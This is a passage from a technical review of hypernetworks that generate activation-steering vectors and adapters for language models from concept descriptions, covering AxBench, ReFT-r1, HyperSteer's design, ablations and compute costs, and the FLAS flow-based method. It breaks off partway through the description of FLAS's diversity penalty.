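# Hypernetworks that generate steering interventions from concept descriptions

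## Steering, prompting and the idea of a trained generator

A steering intervention changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, or by adding a small update to its weights. The older methods are prompting, which adds an instruction to the model's input, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the desired output. Steering falls between the two because it works inside the model, as fine-tuning does, but leaves the original weights frozen and can be removed.

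For most of the method's history, researchers built each intervention separately. To make a model mention rental equipment, they would gather texts about it, compute an intervention from those texts, and start over for the next concept. Newer methods train a single network on many concepts so that it can turn a written description of a concept directly into an intervention. HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer generate changes to activations, while Text-to-LoRA and related methods generate weight updates. In all of these methods, the base model is the frozen language model whose behaviour changes, the concept description is the phrase or sentence naming what the output should show, and the user prompt is the request the base model is answering. One difficulty for this approach is that a description of the wanted output is also all anyone needs to write a prompt.

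### Where an intervention acts

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues developed this description in 2021 by studying very small models. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) gives their notation, in which an attention layer turns the stream x into x + Σh(x), summed over the layer's attention heads, and the feed-forward layer that follows adds its own output in the same way. Layers therefore pass information to each other through the stream. *Talking Heads* traces one such channel in detail, showing that some layers write a feature into a handful of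 directions of the stream and later layers read it from there.

At a chosen layer, software adds a steering vector Δ to the stream vector h, usually at every token position, and the remaining layers process the sum as if an earlier layer had produced it. Δ must have the same length as h. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives that length as 2,304 numbers for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google DeepMind, and 3,584 for the 9-billion version. A steering vector for the smaller model is tiny compared with the model's total of about 2.6 billion parameters.

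A low-rank adapter changes a model's weights. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ of size d × k and uses W₀ + BA in its place, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, so A and B together have far fewer parameters to train than W₀. In practice, BA is also multiplied by α/r, where α is a constant the user sets to control the size of the update.

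In the smaller Gemma 2, the matrix that sends the attention heads' results back towards the residual stream takes in 8 × 256 = 2,048 numbers and puts out 2,304, so it has 4,718,592 weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open-weight models. At that rank, B has 18,432 numbers and A has 16,384. The total of 34,816 is under 1% of the full matrix, but a network that generates the adapter still has to output about fifteen times as many numbers as one that generates a steering vector. Adapting the same matrix in all 26 layers takes 905,216 numbers.

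A fixed Δ makes the same addition whatever the text, while an adapter changes the matrix's output for an input x by BAx, a mixture of r directions whose proportions depend on x. The adapter can therefore have a large effect on some inputs and almost none on others.

### Building a vector for one concept

The simplest recipe is difference in means, or DiffMean. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, run the base model over texts that express a concept and texts that don't, record the residual stream at one layer for every token, average each set and subtract:

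w = (mean of h over texts with the concept) − (mean of h over texts without it)

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for texts about bridges and (2, 1) for the rest. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels what the two sets share and leaves the direction that separates them, w = (3, 0). Wu and colleagues then scale w to length 1 and steer by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength.

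The subtraction captures every systematic difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to the concept. In AxBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes the texts with the concept, and the base model, Gemma, writes the texts without it. Part of w may therefore point from Gemma's prose towards GPT-4o-mini's. The recipe also includes no test of whether adding w to the stream makes the concept appear in the output.

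ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, includes such a check. It trains a vector w by gradient descent on one concept's examples. To measure how strongly the concept is present at each token, it computes ReLU(h · w), the dot product of the stream h and w with negative values set to zero. It averages the k largest of these values over the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to the stream at each token. It then measures how probable the base model makes the example response. The training loss falls as that probability rises, and a penalty pushes the detection values outside the top k towards zero. At test time, ReFT-r1 simply adds the trained vector to the stream, as DiffMean does.

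Optimising for the output alone is not enough. Wu and colleagues also trained a simpler supervised steering vector only to make the example responses more probable, with no detection term, and it ranked last of the methods they tried. They suggest that learning to detect and produce a concept together may be why ReFT-r1 works.

### AxBench

Comparing such methods requires a long list of concepts, which AxBench takes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. A language model then writes a short label for each direction. Wu and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes them for Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. Typical labels are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in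 mathematical contexts". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards particular words and symbols and miss higher-level abstractions, so a good AxBench score is weak evidence of how well a method handles concepts such as honesty or tact.

The main set, Concept500, has 500 concepts. A larger one, Concept16K, has 15,582 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 16,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini answers 72 instructions, drawn from pools of general, coding and arithmetic tasks, and works the concept into each answer. These answers are the concept's own training examples. To save money, all concepts share the same 216 texts without the concept, so the training file for 500 concepts contains 36,216 examples (500 × 72 + 216).

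Wu and colleagues test on fresh user prompts from AlpacaEval, a public collection of instructions for chat models. For each concept, they sample ten prompts, steer the base model at fourteen strengths, and generate up to 128 tokens each time. They use five of the prompts to pick the best strength for that concept and the other five to compute the score. This setup favors steering, since the strength is tuned separately for each vector.

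The prompting baseline gets no such tuning. GPT-4o-mini receives the concept description and writes an instruction, optionally with examples, for the base model to include the concept even where it seems out of place. This instruction goes before the user prompt. For the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", the instruction suggested that an answer about the weather might mention how a sunny day brings joy.

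GPT-4o-mini also acts as the judge. In three separate calls, it scores each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the user prompt, and how fluent it is. Wu and colleagues first tried a single combined score but dropped it because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when the response followed the instruction. The second score is usually called instruction following, but it measures only whether the response is on topic, so a wrong answer about the right subject can get full marks.

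The AxBench score of a response is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For example, marks of (2, 2, 1) give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0.

Wu and colleagues give examples of judged responses from the 9-billion model, which was asked to explain natural selection with positive sentiment as the target concept. Under prompting, the model compared nature to a sculptor and gave a sound account of birds' beaks, receiving marks of (1, 2, 2) and a score of 1.5. With a vector from a sparse autoencoder, it called natural selection "a resounding success" and began to review it as if it were a party with attendees, receiving marks of (1, 1, 2) and a score of 1.2. With the plain supervised vector, it produced incoherent text about good times and friends, which received a 1 for the concept and zeros for the rest.

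When each mark is 0, 1 or 2, a response can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 overall, so any average below 1 must include zeros. An average of 0.7 means that at least three in ten responses got 0 on at least one mark.

In January 2025 Wu and colleagues reported that prompting beat every steering method they tested. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models, prompting scored 0.894, against 0.543 for ReFT-r1, 0.239 for DiffMean and 0.165 for sparse-autoencoder vectors. The gap was widest on the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting scored above 1.07 and ReFT-r1 reached 0.630 at best. By the arithmetic above, at least three quarters of DiffMean's responses and at least 45% of ReFT-r1's scored zero. Prompting scored zero on at least a tenth, perhaps because some of the requests are odd. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and the steering instructions and also marked the results,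 so all these scores partly measure agreement with its interpretation of each concept.

### What counts as a generator

A hypernetwork is a network whose output serves as parameters or an intervention for another network. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) write it as a function H that maps each task t to its own parameters θ = H(t). For steering, t is the concept description, combined in some designs with the user prompt, and θ is a steering vector or the matrices B and A of an adapter. We call such a hypernetwork a generator.

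*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a generator, which requires no examples of good parameters. In a training step for steering, the generator receives a concept description, say of C++ syntax, and outputs Δ. The frozen base model then runs on a user prompt with Δ added to its stream. The loss measures how improbable the base model made a stored response containing C++ syntax, and its gradient passes back through the base model into the generator, whose weights are the only ones to change. The next step may use a different concept, but every concept trains the same weights, so what the generator learns from one can carry over to others.

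Amortization means training a generator once so that each new concept needs no training of its own. Let c be the resources needed to build an intervention for one concept the older way, C the resources needed to train the generator, and g the resources needed to run it once. For n new concepts, the older way uses nc and the generator uses C + ng, so the generator uses less once n exceeds C / (c − g). Here n should count only concepts outside the training set, because C already includes preparing the examples for every training concept. A generator that worked only on its training concepts would just be a compact way to store their interventions.

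c is small on AxBench's prices, at least in money. AxBench puts the cost of ReFT-r1's 144 examples (72 with the concept, 72 without) at about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $130 for 16,000 concepts. That excludes the separate training run for each concept and the search for a steering strength, which takes 70 generated responses per concept (five prompts at fourteen strengths) and three judge calls per response. A generator removes the need for a training run per concept, but the search is still needed unless the generated vectors already have the right magnitude.

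Several procedures resemble a generator because they take a description and produce a steered model. Dictionary look-up is the easiest to confuse with one. A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of labelled directions, so a user can search the labels for "rental services" and add the matching direction to the residual stream. This is amortization of a sort, since the new request needs no training and the autoencoder's training compute is spread over all its directions. But the search can only return a vector that is already in the dictionary. If there is no direction for rental services, the user gets the nearest neighbour, perhaps something about car dealers. Han and colleagues describe the equivalent operation for whole models, called retrieval, as choosing the nearest member of a fixed set. A generator computes its vector from the description, so it can output one that nobody has stored.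 The autoencoder was also trained without descriptions. It learned to reconstruct activations, and its directions were labelled afterwards.

Automated DiffMean is a harder case because it needs no human labour and, unlike the dictionary, returns a new vector for any description. AxBench's pipeline takes a description, has GPT-4o-mini write the 72 responses, runs the base model over them and takes the difference between the average activations. But no network in the pipeline has learned to output interventions, and nothing is learned across concepts. Each new concept still needs its own data, so the five-hundredth takes as much generated text and as many passes through the base model as the first, and its vector is no better for the 499 that came before. Automation does make c smaller, and for somebody with only a few concepts to steer it may well be the better choice.

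GPT-4o-mini can expand a concept description into a steering instruction. It is trained once and handles any new concept in one pass, without examples, so this kind of prompting meets the cost condition about as well as any generator does. However, the instruction is text, and it enters the base model as extra tokens, which the model processes with its ordinary weights. The instruction changes the activations, as any change of input would, but it doesn't serve as parameters, and nothing is added to the residual stream from outside. Prompting is therefore not a hypernetwork under the definition. In practice, it is the generator's closest rival, because it starts from the same description and also needs no training for a new concept.

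An experiment in AxBench's appendix does train a generator. Wu and colleagues first trained ReFT-r1 vectors for the roughly 16,000 concepts of the larger set. They then added a linear layer to a copy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and fine-tuned it to read a concept description and output the matching vector, keeping the 500 test concepts out of the training data. The loss compared the output with the ready-made vector by squared error and by angle, without running the base model under steering. This differs from the procedure Han and colleagues describe, but the result is still a generator because it uses the same weights for all concepts and produces a vector for a new description in one forward pass.

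The network was partly successful. Given the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching* as a description, it produced a vector that most favoured tokens such as "ethical" and "moral", although Wu and colleagues found that it did better with English. On the 500 concepts it had never seen, steering at layer 20 scored 0.415 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.466 on the 9-billion-parameter model. ReFT-r1 vectors trained on those concepts scored 0.509 and 0.630, so the network's scores were about a fifth lower on the smaller model and a quarter lower on the larger one. DiffMean, which also used examples of each concept, scored only 0.178 and 0.322.

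## HyperSteer: one vector for each description and user prompt

HyperSteer, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2025, trains its generator on how well the steered base model predicts example responses, so nobody has to train a vector for each concept beforehand. The network in AxBench's appendix instead learned to copy ready-made ReFT-r1 vectors, and its only input was the concept description. The best version of HyperSteer also takes in the user prompt, so the same description gives a different vector for each prompt.

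HyperSteer steers the two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models that AxBench uses, and the public AxBench code from Wu and colleagues now includes a demonstration of it. *Jiuding Sun*, an online bibliography of the first author's work, lists HyperSteer only as a preprint. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evaluate HyperSteer as one of 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*.

### From description to vector

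Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with the description "references to measurements, specifications, and characteristics of objects" and the user prompt "Explain the basics of area and perimeter." In the cross-attention version, which scores best, the base model first processes the user prompt without steering. HyperSteer records the residual stream at layer 20, which in the smaller model is a vector of 2,304 numbers for each prompt token.

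The description goes into the generator, a second transformer that starts as a copy of the base model with its last few layers removed. Training updates this copy but not the base model. Each of its layers has an attention step that gives each description token information from the tokens before it. Sun and colleagues add a second attention step, called cross-attention. This step computes a query from each description token, compares it with keys computed from the recorded vectors of the user prompt, and gives the token a mixture of those vectors, weighted by how well their keys match the query. An ordinary feed-forward layer follows the cross-attention.

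By the last layer, the vector at the final description token has had the chance to collect information from the whole description and from the user prompt. An MLP, a small feed-forward network, turns that single vector into the steering vector:

Δ = MLP(vector at the last token, last layer)

The software then adds Δ to the base model's stream at layer 20 and every token position. In the illustration, the steered model explains perimeter with a 3 m by 4 m rectangle and works out the answer, 14 m, while the unsteered model gives only a general definition.

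The training loss measures how improbable AxBench's example responses are under the steered base model. Its gradient passes back through the frozen layers above layer 20 to reach Δ and the generator. The smaller model has 26 layers and the larger has 42, so the gradient crosses many more frozen layers in the larger model.

The generator is very large for a network that outputs one vector. For the smaller Gemma, it has 22 layers, each with about 1.18 times as many parameters as a normal layer because of the added cross-attention. This makes it 0.998 times the size of the base model. Its 2.6 billion parameters are roughly seventy times the 37 million or so needed to store 16,000 separate ReFT-r1 vectors. HyperSteer is therefore an inefficient way to store vectors for known concepts, and its size can be justified only by its use for new concepts or for fitting vectors to each request.

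The loss contains no detection term, and the cross-attention generator is also trained without texts that lack the concept. It still scores 0.608 on the smaller model for concepts absent from its training data, compared with 0.509 for ReFT-r1 vectors trained on their own concepts. This is surprising because the plain supervised vector, also trained without a detection term, came last in AxBench. A detection term may matter less when the vector can vary with the request.

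ReFT-r1 also used detection to set the scale of its vectors. The versions of HyperSteer that take in the user prompt don't fix the length of Δ, so the generator can make it longer for some requests than for others. The version that takes in only the description outputs a vector of length 1 and, like ReFT-r1, needs an extra pass over evaluation texts to measure how strongly the concept shows up and set the magnitude. Even for the cross-attention version, Sun and colleagues still searched over steering strengths, as in AxBench, and produced their sample responses with the strength that scored best in evaluation.

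### Three versions with different inputs

Sun and colleagues trained three versions of the generator. The description-only version, which they call "No Context", receives only the concept description. The joint-text version ("In Context Learning") receives the description followed by the user prompt, both as text. The cross-attention version receives the description as text and the user prompt as the base model's activations. The AxBench scores below are for 500 concepts absent from the generator's training set.

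| Version | Input besides the description | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | none | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| Joint text | text of the user prompt | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| Cross-attention | base model's activations on the user prompt | 0.608 | 0.934 |

Adding the text of the user prompt raises the score by 0.107 on the smaller model and 0.127 on the larger. Replacing that text with activations adds another 0.128 and 0.174. The size of the generator doesn't explain this, because Sun and colleagues removed layers from the cross-attention version to keep the parameter counts equal. However, the training settings differed slightly. On the smaller model, for example, the cross-attention version used batches of 12 examples and the others used batches of 6.

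It isn't obvious why activations work better than text, since the base model computes them from that text and they add no information about the request. One plausible reason is that Δ has to work with the vectors already in the stream. Cross-attention gives the generator these vectors, while the joint-text version would have to estimate them. Another is that the joint-text version has to learn where the description ends and the request begins. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

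These results do suggest that end-to-end training is not the main source of the improvement. AxBench's copying network, which also took only the description as input, scored 0.415 on the smaller model and 0.466 on the larger one. HyperSteer's description-only version scores slightly lower on the smaller model. It scores higher on the larger one, but there its generator is itself a copy of the 9-billion-parameter model.

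The cross-attention version's score of 0.608 on the smaller model is still short of reliable control. By the same arithmetic as for the AxBench averages, it means that at least 39% of the responses scored zero. For the description-only version, at least 62% did.

Only the description-only version produces a concept vector in the usual sense. It gives the same Δ for "measurements" whatever the user asks, so someone could run the generator once, store 2,304 numbers and delete the generator. The other two versions produce a new Δ for every pair of description and user prompt. For 500 concepts with ten requests each, they produce 5,000 vectors instead of 500. The generator therefore has to stay in memory with the base model and run for every request, even when the concept never changes. In the amortization formula, g then applies to each request instead of each concept.

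Some later work has gone back to reusable vectors. *VISTA* (2026) describes a hypernetwork, inspired by HyperSteer, that steers Llama 3 8B towards an individual user's values. Another part of the system infers those values from a few survey answers. For multiple-choice questions, the hypernetwork outputs one vector per user and has only 2.4 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as HyperSteer uses for the smaller Gemma. Its task is much narrower, because it only has to steer the choice among answer letters and doesn't have to interpret arbitrary descriptions.

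### What comes from HyperDAS

HyperSteer's cross-attention design comes from *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from an overlapping team. HyperDAS is a hypernetwork built to find where a language model stores an attribute, such as the country of a city. It takes a description of the attribute, attends to the base model's activations on two prompts, and selects token positions and a few directions of the stream. It then copies that part of the stream from the second prompt into the first. If the second prompt mentions Paris and the change makes the model answer "France" to a question about Vienna, the selected part probably encodes the country. HyperSteer keeps the description encoder, the cross-attention and the MLP, but drops the second prompt and the selection of positions and directions. It also attends to only one layer of the base model, whereas HyperDAS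 attends to all of them.

HyperDAS also exposed a risk in giving a hypernetwork both the description and the prompt. The network could decide whether to intervene by checking if the two concerned the same attribute, without ever locating that attribute. Sun, Huang and colleagues masked part of the prompt to block this shortcut. They worried more generally that a powerful hypernetwork might add new information to the model instead of finding what was already there.

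HyperSteer's generator is as large as the smaller base model and has access to the request, so it could in principle work out part of a suitable answer and pass it on through Δ. Adding information this way is fine for steering, but it means that a good score for the cross-attention version is only weak evidence that Gemma has its own direction for measurements or legal terms. The description-only version can't tailor Δ to the request, so its lower score better indicates how much a single direction can do.

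### Changing the generator

Sun and colleagues tested several design choices on the smaller model, with one pass through the training data and a test set of only ten concepts. They reported scores for held-in concepts, which were in the training set, and for held-out ones.

| Generator | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, random start | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| Cross-attention, pretrained start, 2 blocks | 0.707 | 0.549 |
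| Cross-attention, pretrained start, 4 blocks | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Cross-attention, pretrained start, 8 blocks | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| Cross-attention, pretrained start, 20 blocks | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| Description only, copying ReFT-r1 vectors | 0.511 | 0.375 |
| Description only, end-to-end training | 0.517 | 0.340 |

With a pretrained start, the generator begins with Gemma's weights, and only the cross-attention weights, which Gemma doesn't have, are initialized randomly. This raises the held-in score by 0.132 and the held-out score by 0.041. The larger held-in gain is a little odd, because knowledge of language from pretraining ought to help most with descriptions not seen in training. Randomly initialized weights may need more than one pass through the data. HyperDAS got no benefit from pretrained weights, but its descriptions named a small set of attributes, so they required less knowledge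 of language.

The held-out difference is hard to trust because the test set is small. AxBench uses ten user prompts per concept, so ten concepts give at most 100 responses. Raising the scores of just three responses from 0 to 1.5 would be enough to produce the gap of 0.041. The held-in gap is about three times as large and more likely to be real.

Depth has the opposite pattern. Going from 2 blocks to 20 (a block is one layer of the generator) raises the score by 0.026 on held-in concepts and 0.074 on held-out ones, with nearly two thirds of the held-out gain coming between 2 and 4 blocks. These differences are small enough for the same caution to apply, though scores rise at every step for both sets of concepts. For anyone deploying the method, it may be more useful to know that a shallow generator retains most of the performance. With 8 blocks it keeps 98% of the 20-block version's held-out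 score, and with 2 blocks it keeps 88%.

The last two rows compare training objectives. In the copying setup, the generator learns to reproduce each training concept's ready-made ReFT-r1 vector Δ*, as AxBench's network did, with a loss that again combines angle and squared error:

1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖²

Copying does better on held-out concepts, and end-to-end training does very slightly better on held-in ones. Sun and colleagues call the two roughly comparable, and ten concepts are too few to support a stronger conclusion. They chose end-to-end training.

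End-to-end training makes sense even without a difference in the scores. Copying requires training a ReFT-r1 vector for each training concept, which is the work the generator was supposed to replace. It also can't train the best-performing versions, which generate a vector for each pair of concept and user prompt. ReFT-r1 produces only one vector per concept, so there is no separate vector to copy for "measurements when the user asks about area and perimeter". End-to-end training needs only an example response, and AxBench has one for every pair in its training data.

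### How the vectors vary

The cross-attention version computes a new vector for every request, so its vectors for one concept might have little in common. To check this, Sun and colleagues generated 2,500 vectors, 250 for each of ten held-out concepts, and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Vectors for the same concept were strongly aligned across user prompts. The generator seems to start from something like a shared direction for the concept and adjust it to each prompt. This result is informative only for the versions that take in the user prompt, because the description-only version produces the same vector for every prompt, so their similarity is always 1.

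Vectors for different concepts also resembled each other more than they did in the description-only version. Sun and colleagues attribute this to wording and structure that the user prompts share. That explanation fits the comparison, since only the cross-attention version receives those prompts.

The vectors may also overlap because they all push Gemma towards the writing style of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote every response in the training data. Those responses do differ from what Gemma usually writes. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to a model. For Gemma, the GPT-4o-mini responses had a long tail of high values, while Gemma's own responses stayed in a much narrower range. But the description-only version is trained on the same responses and its vectors overlap less, so style can't fully explain the overlap.

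HyperSteer also reports a preliminary experiment that trained on responses written by Gemma, which led to lower steering scores. The paper suggests that Gemma's responses, produced by prompting it to include the concept, may have been worse examples, or that the judge, again GPT-4o-mini, may give higher scores to text that sounds like its own. If the second explanation is right, part of HyperSteer's score comes from imitating the judge and would disappear with a different one.

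In every layer of the generator, nearly all the description tokens attend mostly to the same token of the user prompt, or the same few. So the generator probably doesn't match the two texts word by word, for example by linking "measurements" in a description to "perimeter" in the request. It may be picking up a rough summary of the request from a few positions, since by layer 20 the base model has already gathered information from earlier tokens into later ones. But attention weights are only an indirect sign of what a network uses, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether removing those tokens changes Δ.

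### Where it fails

The sample responses include five failures, all on held-out concepts. They show what a response that scores zero on AxBench can look like, but not how often each kind of failure happens, because Sun and colleagues chose the examples.

Most often, the concept doesn't appear. For example, when the concept was "proper nouns and names" and the user asked how to sew a button onto a shirt, the steered model gave sensible directions but didn't name anyone. When prompted to include the concept instead of being steered, the same model mentioned Savile Row, the London street known for its tailors.

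The concept "specific identifiers or entries in a structured data format" accounts for three of the five failures. When asked about President's Day, the steered model wrote an ordinary paragraph with no structured data and falsely claimed that the holiday is known as National Founders' Day. Sun and colleagues label this example a success at instruction following. AxBench's judge could well score it the same way, because the second mark is for staying on topic rather than for accuracy.

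Another user asked for the total profit percentage over several quarters, with the solution in JSON. The concept and the request called for the same thing, but the steered model still answered in plain prose. Sun and colleagues again count the instruction as followed, which seems generous.

In the third example, the user asked for every reply to be a program in Malbolge, a deliberately unreadable programming language. The steered model returned a JSON object containing an identifier and a line of Python. Sun and colleagues mark this as a failure on both counts. The reply isn't Malbolge, but a JSON object with an identifier looks very much like the concept in the description. A reader can disagree with the paper's labels even on these few examples, and GPT-4o-mini's marks rely on thousands of judgments of the same kind.

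The remaining failure is the opposite one, in which the steered model wrote about the concept but did not answer the question. The description was "key phrases related to personal aspirations and career transitions", and the user asked how to tell from online reviews whether a restaurant is popular. The model began to talk about nurturing a career, then broke off and apologized for having been "sidetracked thinking about my next promotion".

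Some descriptions fit certain requests easily. For a recipe request, the same structured-data concept led the model to put the whole recipe in curly braces with labelled fields, and the recipe was still usable. A generator that receives the user prompt could in principle learn to fit each concept to each request, but the button and restaurant examples suggest that it hasn't learned to do this reliably when the concept and the request have little in common.

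### The cost of training

Sun and colleagues compared the training costs of HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 in teraFLOPs, where one teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. They first trained ReFT-r1 vectors for ten concepts and recorded the best loss these reached on test examples. Training one such vector took about 666 teraFLOPs. They then trained cross-attention generators on sets of between 10 and 16,000 concepts, always including those ten, and stopped each run when it reached the same loss on the ten. Dividing the compute of a run by its number of training concepts c gave points that they fitted with this curve:

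f(c) = 87.7 + 1521 · exp(−0.0034c) teraFLOPs per concept

With 10 concepts the formula gives about 1,558 teraFLOPs per concept, more than twice the cost of a ReFT-r1 vector. The exponential term shrinks quickly as c grows, and with 1,000 concepts the figure is down to 138. Setting f(c) equal to 666 gives the break-even point:

exp(−0.0034c) = (666 − 87.7) / 1521 ≈ 0.380, so c ≈ 284

For fewer than about 284 known concepts, training vectors one at a time would take less compute. At 16,000 concepts, the exponential term in the fitted curve is practically zero, so the whole run takes 16,000 × 87.7, or about 1.4 million teraFLOPs, as much as training roughly 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors. The break-even point and this total are calculated from the fitted curve, and Sun and colleagues report neither. In their plot, the largest run uses 0.07 times as much compute per concept as ReFT-r1, while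 the curve levels off at 0.13 times. With the plotted value, the run would take as much compute as about 1,100 vectors.

Whether the generator saves compute depends on which concepts somebody wants. If they want all 16,000 in the training set, it takes about 13% of the compute that separate training runs would. If they want only new concepts, it saves compute only after replacing about 2,100 separate runs, before counting the compute used to run it. A small project that needs 50 concepts has no reason to train a generator, though it might use one that somebody else has trained.

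The curve also gives some indication of whether learning some concepts makes others easier to learn. Multiplying f(c) by c gives the total compute for each run, which falls from about 191,000 teraFLOPs at 300 concepts to 136,000 at 1,150. Taken literally, a generator trained on almost four times as many concepts reaches the target on the original ten with less total compute. That would be strong evidence that what the generator learns from one concept helps it with others, but the drop could also be an artifact of fitting a smooth exponential to a limited number of runs. Beyond that range the total rises again, and by the largest runs it grows in proportion to the number of concepts, so adding more no longer reduces the compute per concept.

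The ten concepts in the comparison were in every training set, so the curve shows how much compute a generator needs to match ReFT-r1's loss on familiar concepts, but not on unfamiliar ones. Matching that loss also does not necessarily mean matching ReFT-r1's AxBench score. The appendix defines the target using ReFT-r1's joint loss, which includes the detection penalty, but the cross-attention generator trains without one. The comparison may therefore not use quite the same loss for both methods.

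The compute figures also leave out data generation. The largest run needs about 1.15 million responses (72 for each of 16,000 concepts), though at AxBench's prices they add at most about $130.

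## FLAS and UniSteer: moving activations along a path set by the description

HyperSteer fits its vector to each request but adds the same vector at every token position. Two systems from May 2026 instead move each activation separately, in several small steps. At each step, a trained network takes the activation's current value and the concept description and outputs the direction of the next move. FLAS (flow-based activation steering), introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns these directions from the text the steered model produces, as HyperSteer does. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns them from recorded activations.

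### Velocity fields and Euler steps

A velocity field assigns a direction and a speed to every point in a space, much as a weather map assigns a wind to every place. In steering, the points are activations, and the velocity v(h, t, c) depends on the activation h, a time t and the concept description c. Following the field from h for a total time T gives the steered activation. The exact path solves the differential equation dh/dt = v(h, t, c). In practice, software approximates it with N short straight moves, called Euler steps:

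h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c), for k = 0, …, N − 1

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, (x, y), and the velocity for some concept were (1, x). With T = 3 and N = 3, each step lasts one unit of time, and an activation at (0, 0) moves like this:

| Step | Position | Velocity there | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
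| 3 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |

A single step of length 3 would keep the starting velocity and end at (3, 0). The exact path ends at (3, 4.5), so even three steps only approximate it. A second token whose activation starts at (1, 0) ends at (4, 6) after three steps. It moves by (3, 6), while the first token moved by (3, 3), although the concept and T are the same.

Adding a fixed vector is the special case of a flow whose velocity is the same δ at every point and time. Each of the N steps adds (T/N)δ, so the total is Tδ regardless of where the activation started or how many steps it took. This is the older formula h + αδ, with T as the strength α. If δ is (1, 2) and T is 3, both tokens move by (3, 6). *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) derives a similar result for image generators. Its method moves activations along a curve learned for a concept, and reduces to adding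 a fixed vector if the curve is straight.

### How FLAS computes a velocity

FLAS has two parts, a frozen concept encoder and a single trainable FlowBlock. The encoder uses the base model's token embedding and first two layers to turn the description into one vector per token. The FlowBlock is built like one extra transformer layer and, on the smaller Gemma, has under 4% as many parameters as HyperSteer's generator.

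At each Euler step, the FlowBlock takes the layer 20 activations for all token positions and adds a vector that encodes the time t. It then applies cross-attention, in which a query from each position in the base model's text is compared with keys computed from the description. Each position receives its own mixture of the description's vectors, so FLAS can give every token its own velocity. In HyperSteer's cross-attention, the queries come from the description's tokens and the keys from the base model's text, which results in one vector for the whole text.

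Causal self-attention then lets each position use information from earlier positions, and an MLP processes the result. The velocity is the FlowBlock's output minus its input. After the last step, layer 21 receives the moved activations in place of the originals.

The FlowBlock starts with weights from the corresponding Gemma layer. At the start of training, small gates scale down what its parts add, so it hardly changes the activations.

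### Flow time as a strength control

Jin and colleagues train on AxBench's larger concept set, using only responses that contain the concept. As in HyperSteer, the loss measures how improbable the stored response is under the steered base model.

Jin and colleagues also draw T at random between 0.5 and 2 in each training step, so that users can choose from a range of strengths. With a fixed T, the FlowBlock would learn velocities suited to only one strength, and changing T afterwards would move activations into regions it wasn't trained on. In the main tests, they set T = 2 for every concept, so they skip the per-concept search over strengths that AxBench uses and that Sun and colleagues kept for HyperSteer.

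T can be set above 2, but the FlowBlock then has to extrapolate. With three steps, it computes its last velocity at time 2T/3. Training covers times up to about 1.33, and T = 4 requires a velocity at 2.67.

When paths bend, changing T changes an intervention's direction as well as its strength, so Jin and colleagues' description of T as separating the two is only approximately true. In the two-dimensional example, halving T to 1.5 leads to (1.5, 0.75), which isn't halfway to (3, 3). In the trained model, however, T acts mainly as a strength control once a path has finished bending, because the later steps all point in similar directions.

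### Keeping concepts apart

Jin and colleagues found that early in training, the language-modeling loss gives only a weak signal for telling concepts apart, and the velocities for different concepts can collapse into one direction. A push that makes all the stored responses more probable lowers the loss on every example, while a push towards rental equipment lowers it on very few. An obvious candidate for the shared push is one towards the style of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the responses.

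To prevent this, they add a diversity penalty. For each example i in a training batch, they average the velocity of the last Euler step over all token positions, giving v̄ᵢ. The penalty is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of examples with different concepts:

L_div = mean of cos(v̄ᵢ, v̄ⱼ) over pairs with cᵢ ≠ cⱼ

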